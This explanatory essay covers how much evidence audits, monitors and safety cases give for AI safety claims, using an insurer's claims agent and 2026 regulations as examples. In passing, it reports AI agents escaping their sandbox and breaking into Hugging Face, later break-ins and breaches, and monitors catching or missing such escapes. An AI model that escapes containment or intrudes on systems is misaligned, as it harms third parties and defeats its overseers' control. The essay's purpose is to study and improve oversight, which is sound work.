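The judge flags 1.079% of the claims on average, and the formula corrects this to the true 0.1%. With 600 claims, however, the margin of error is about one percentage point either way, ten times the rate the insurer wants to measure. The insurer must also estimate the judge's own error rates from cases with known answers. In an example from Lee and colleagues, getting an interval 10 percentage points wide takes about 200 such cases, and an interval that wide would be useless for a rate of 0.1%.

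*Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead adjusts the threshold that a system has to pass. To show that fewer than 0.1% of claims go wrong, the insurer would have to show that the judge flags fewer than 1.079%. The judge would flag 1% even if the agent were perfect. Distinguishing 1% from 1.079% would take more than 40,000 claims, even if the insurer knew the false-alarm rate exactly. It would therefore be cheaper to have people check each flagged case and remove the false alarms.

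### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule also works for failure rates, but the assessor then needs a prior curve that covers every possible rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that people tend to choose a curve because it is mathematically convenient. When a test finds few or no failures, it provides too little data to correct a bad choice, so the result depends heavily on the curve.

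Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and other reliability researchers have developed a method that needs less, called conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). They first applied it to conventional safety systems, such as those that protect nuclear plants. The assessor states only what they can defend, for instance "I am 90% confident that the failure rate meets our engineering goal". Infinitely many curves fit that statement, and CBI uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. If n independent tests show no failure, the confidence that the failure rate is below a limit b is at least:

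θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n)

Here ε is the engineering goal and θ is the prior confidence that the system meets it. The worst curve puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the remaining 1 − θ just above the limit, where a bad system is hardest to distinguish from a good one.

Zhao and colleagues use self-driving cars as their example. The RAND Corporation calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. Under CBI, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

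The next table applies the formula to the insurer, with a goal of 1 wrong refusal in 10,000 and a claimed limit of 1 in 1,000. It accounts for reviewers recognising only 80% of wrong refusals.

| Confidence beforehand that the agent meets the goal | Confidence in the limit after 600 clean checks | Clean checks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 1,040 |
| 50% | 61% | 4,090 |
| 10% | 15% | 7,140 |

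Without any prior, the insurer needed 3,750 clean checks. Strong evidence from elsewhere, such as a thorough review of how the agent applies each clause, could reduce that number by almost three quarters. A single clean audit adds little in any row.

CBI is stricter in other respects. No number of tests without a failure can support a limit below the engineering goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in anything better. CBI also requires much more testing after a failure. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a claim made after a single fatality needs 3.9 billion miles under CBI, but 1.15 billion if every failure rate is assumed to be equally likely beforehand.

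The method can also use evidence from before an update. Suppose version A of a car has driven the 69 million miles, and the assessor is 99% confident that version B is no worse. Version B then needs to drive 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% confident, version B needs 170 million, more than version A did, because the assessor has replaced a strong belief that the car meets the goal with a weaker belief that version B is no worse than version A.

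*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains that the worst curve depends on the claim, so a curve that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. For example, an insurer that used the worst curve for "the rate is below 0.1%" to estimate the average failure rate could get an answer that is too optimistic. The basic formula also assumes independent tests, and small departures from independence can change the result greatly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extend CBI to cases where an assessor doubts that assumption.

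Poor records can also undermine the method. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Assessors who tried to interpret such logs cautiously could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The model also assumes that each case has been labelled correctly, but the insurer's reviewers miss one wrong refusal in five.

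### Are the priors arbitrary?

One objection to all these Bayesian figures is that somebody made up the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating it from how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of faults. For a new kind of AI failure, hardly any such records exist, and any records would leave out the faults that nobody has found. So a supplier that wants a good result can set the prior probability of a fault at 1%, where a critic would set it at 50%.

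Although the supplier and the critic still disagree about the agent after a clean audit, they can agree on how strong the evidence is. If the audit has a sensitivity of 75%, a clean result divides the odds of a fault by four, whatever the prior. The supplier's estimate of the probability of a fault falls from 1% to 0.25%, and the critic's falls from 50% to 20%.

The calculation also works in reverse. If the insurer wants to claim after this audit that the probability of a fault is below 1%, its prior must have been below 3.9%. The claim fails unless the insurer can openly justify that prior.

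Priors are hard to avoid entirely. The RAND method uses none, yet the mileage it requires differs by only one mile from the Bayesian result for a prior that treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which nobody believes about a car. The limit of 3/(ns) still correctly describes how often a bad system would pass, but anyone who reads it as the probability that the agent is safe implicitly assumes a prior.

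CBI partly answers the objection, because it replaces a whole curve with one or two numbers that other people can dispute. Someone still has to choose those numbers, and moving θ from 90% to 10% raises the number of clean checks the insurer needs from 1,040 to 7,140. The choice would matter less with a long run of evidence. The tapeworm study, for example, started from a prior of 50% and then used ten years of surveys. Three independent clean audits with a sensitivity of 75% would lower even the critic's estimate to 1.5%, but an insurer will struggle to get three independent audits of the same system if its agent changes every quarter and its auditors share blind spots.

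## What kind of audit must stand behind a safety claim?

Suppose the agent's supplier tells the insurer that independent auditors examined the agent and found nothing wrong. The insurer still needs an argument that connects the auditors' work to a conclusion about the agent. Engineers call the written version of this argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did.

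### Where an audit enters the argument

A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each. Suppose the insurer adds a monitor, a second program that rereads every refusal. Its main claim might be that wrong refusals cost claimants little, with three smaller claims underneath:

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
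| The agent rarely refuses a valid claim | Reviewers recheck a sample of settled claims |
| If a new fault appears, the monitor reveals it within days | Testers run the monitor on refusals they know to be wrong |
| The insurer can find and repay everyone affected | Staff search the records for a known set of cases |

The audit in the first row is direct evidence about the agent's behaviour, while the audit in the second is evidence that a monitor works. A tested monitor can support a broader safety claim because it checks every claim the agent makes instead of a sample, but that safety claim is only as reliable as the test of the monitor.

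OpenAI has published evidence of this sort about its own monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company replayed recorded activity from the Hugging Face breach through its expanded monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the sealed environment they ran in), more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In September, the monitors flagged a new escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

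The replay shows that the monitors can catch that attack. But OpenAI knew about the attack when it expanded the monitors, so the replay is weak evidence about other kinds of attack. The September escape is better evidence because nobody had planned it. Still, catching it was a single success, and OpenAI's account would not include any escape that the monitors missed.

### When nobody has measured the audit

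A safety case that concludes a fault is probably absent because auditors found nothing also needs the premise that they would probably have found the fault if it were present. Without that premise, the same argument would work for an auditor who never opened a file. If nobody has measured the audit's sensitivity, a sceptical reader can assume that it is close to zero and that the clean result hardly changes the odds of a fault.

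Even careful testing by a developer can miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had learned and then restored limited access. A safety case that relied on the old evaluations would have had no evidence about those failures, however good the results.

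An insensitive audit makes the monitor it tests look better than it is. Suppose there are 100 wrong refusals and the monitor flags 50. Auditors recheck everything the monitor passed, and the insurer estimates the monitor's sensitivity from all the wrong refusals that either the monitor or the auditors found.

| Share of the monitor's misses that auditors recognise | Misses they find | Apparent sensitivity of the monitor |
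|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 50% |
| 80% | 40 | 56% |
| 20% | 10 | 83% |
| 0% | 0 | 100% |

The case in the last row could easily happen if the auditors and the monitor both rely on a claim file that leaves out the crucial fact. The insurer can avoid this error by planting wrong refusals itself, so that the total doesn't depend on what the auditors find. However, planted cases may be easier to spot than natural ones.

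### Limited and reasonable assurance

Professional standards for accountants distinguish limited assurance from reasonable assurance, which requires more work and gives more confidence. An accountant offering limited assurance typically writes that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material error. One offering reasonable assurance gives a positive opinion, for instance that the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects.

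Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, extend this idea to companies that develop the most capable AI models. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Duration | Access | Independence | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
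| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, incident records, staff interviews | Accredited auditors with several sources of income; waiting periods for staff who change sides | $1 million or more | Problems in anything outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Someone other than the developer pays; an oversight body can inspect the audit | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
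| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

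The levels mainly help readers see what the auditors took on trust. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's word, and at AAL-2 they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. But the levels describe how hard auditors look rather than how often they succeed, and the last column contains only expectations. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, tools that read a model's internals improved detection on some models and reduced it on others, so an AAL-2 audit may not be much better than an AAL-1 audit at detecting a given fault.

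Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state their scope, exclusions, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. They don't list a detection rate, which would be a useful addition. They also suggest checking whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. This would expose careless work, but two auditors can agree because both missed the same fault.

### Cost, secrecy and competence

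The simplest objection to an audit is its cost. Brundage and colleagues admit that the figures in the table are loose estimates, but even $1 million is only 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year. They expect automation to lower the price and suggest cheaper audits where a mistake would matter less. The objection is much stronger for the insurer. Its fault costs claimants $240,000 a year in wrong refusals, which is less than the $300,000 that an audit to find that fault alone would cost. The insurer would do better to pay for more reviewers and ask the supplier for evidence about the model.

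Companies also worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or the model itself. Brundage and colleagues note that firms planning a merger already share secrets in isolated "clean rooms", and suggest similar arrangements in which auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets each side keep its material hidden from the other, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Published reports can leave out sensitive details, provided the auditor confirms that the summary is fair. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise train its model on them.

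Competence is harder to ensure because it conflicts with independence. Few people know enough to audit a frontier model, and many of them own shares in companies that make such models. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and let other specialists take part if they disclose their shares. They also propose accreditation, training for academics and an oversight body that can withdraw an auditor's credentials.

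Dependence on a client's fees causes a similar problem. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get about 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues therefore want alternatives to having developers pay their own auditors. Their case for more auditing also deserves some caution, because several of them work for organisations that test AI systems.

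### What the evidence covered in three claims from 2026

Anthropic published a system card for two models in June 2026. The card's summary, *Claude Fable 5*, rates "alignment risk", broadly the risk that a model acts harmfully against its developer's intentions, as low. It separately concludes that the models remain well below Anthropic's human engineers at AI research and development, and reports that outside testing by METR was consistent with this. Anthropic cites METR's testing only for the conclusion about research ability, not for the low risk rating.

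A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 built on the earlier assessment. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had rated very low risk, and showed no new concerning alignment properties. This is a sensible way to reuse evidence, but any fault the tests missed in Fable 5 could also go unnoticed in Opus 5. The wording is also inconsistent, with "low" in the June summary and "very low" in the July card, though this may be because the June card also covers Mythos 5.

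The date of a claim also matters, because a developer's logs can already contain evidence that bears on a rating but wasn't used in it. The Opus 5 card is dated 24 July, the day Anthropic identified the first three break-ins from its old test runs. The June card came out while those break-ins were still undiscovered. This timing doesn't prove that either rating was wrong.

Anthropic's earlier risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 has a much clearer scope. Anthropic argues that the model poses no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes, and calls the risk "very low but not negligible". The report excludes cases in which people's harmful intentions play the central role. An insurer can see at once that the rating does not cover wrong refusals.

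In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for training, containing and monitoring models, including tamper-proof records and live monitoring with high recall (sensitivity). The guidelines do not cover deployment, so a safety case that followed them would not support a claim about the finished product.

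The reviewers work for OpenAI, so they are not independent in the auditor's sense. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would each be able to veto a run. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions.

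OpenAI's leaders proposed that every company should prove its safeguards adequate before a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. They favour setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published perplexity values come from its internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. An outside auditor with access to that code could check the values.

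### Who must audit, and how often

Illinois became the first US state to require such audits when its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law's strictest duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that each of these developers must retain an independent third party for an annual audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also sets requirements for auditors' competence, screening for conflicts of interest and publication of the report.

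The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act and whether its internal controls ensure compliance. This differs from checking how the model behaves. A developer could follow its published safety framework and pass the audit even though its model has a fault that the framework does not address.

California has focused on who may do the auditing. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. According to a digest from before the signing, published by CalMatters, AB 1405 would let the state investigate auditors and remove them from the registry for violations. A registry makes it easier to check an auditor's standing, but registration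 doesn't show that the auditor finds faults.

In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who would assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. These audits would provide evidence about the monitors, which could be valuable if the auditors plant failures and publish the detection rates. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, and the commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) include no audit interval. The companies are to develop standards together, and thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*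 reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027.

If audits were annual, a fault that only an audit could find would last six months on average, even if the audits never missed one. With the insurer's sensitivity of 38%, the average would be just over two years, and the claimants would lose about $510,000 instead of the $127,000 they lose under quarterly audits.

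Brundage and colleagues propose auditing things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. They also propose a review after each major release or serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. An audit's conclusion would expire when the model or its safeguards changed materially. Under this proposal, the Illinois interval suits an audit of company procedures but is too long for an audit of a model's behaviour.

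### Reporting deadlines that start on discovery

Legal deadlines for reporting an incident usually run from when the company learns of it, not from when it happens. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act generally allows 15 days after the provider becomes aware of a serious incident, with shorter limits for deaths and disrupted critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery of a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours from when the developer learns of an incident, and Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports a 72-hour limit for Illinois too.

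These differences matter little for a failure that stays hidden for months. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. These laws might not cover the breach, but if they did, a 72-hour limit counted from 12 August would allow a report up to 57 days after the breach, and a 15-day limit up to 69 days after. Finding the breach within a week would have shortened the delay by up to 47 days, about four times the 12-day difference between the two deadlines.

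A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for failures, since they don't have to report what they never find. Some rules reduce this incentive by counting from when the company has good reason to believe an incident occurred, but someone must still notice the evidence. A duty to audit helps because it forces the company to look. Regulators could also require every report to state both when the failure began and when the company found it, which would make late discoveries visible.

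### Wording the claim

Suppose the insurer's quarterly audit finds nothing and the marketing department writes: "Independent audits confirm that our claims agent makes no wrongful refusals." The sentence names no version, date or sample, and treats a failure to find errors as proof that there are none. With invented details, a claim that the audit could support would read:

> On 1 and 2 July 2026, reviewers from an outside firm rechecked the first 600 claims that version 3.2 of our agent settled in that period. They looked only for refusals of valid claims, not for underpayments or delays, and found none. In an earlier blind test, the same reviewers recognised 40 of the 50 wrong refusals we had planted. An audit of this size would miss a fault affecting 1 valid claim in 1,000 about 62% of the time. If the sample is representative, the result is consistent at 95% confidence with a failure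 rate of up to 0.62%. The reviewers saw only the claim file and the policy, so they could not recognise a refusal that was wrong because of facts missing from both. The sample included no storm claims. This statement expires when the model changes, or on 1 October 2026 at the latest.

The audit is called "quarterly", but its dates show that the reviewers saw less than two days' worth of claims. Their 40 successes on the 50 planted cases are also consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 66% to 90%. At the low end, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 0.75%, which is the figure a cautious insurer would publish.

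The full statement above is too long for an advertisement. A shorter version can still be honest if it gives the audit's weakness alongside its result: "Reviewers found no wrong refusals in 600 claims from 1 and 2 July. A check of this size misses a 1-in-1,000 fault about six times in ten."
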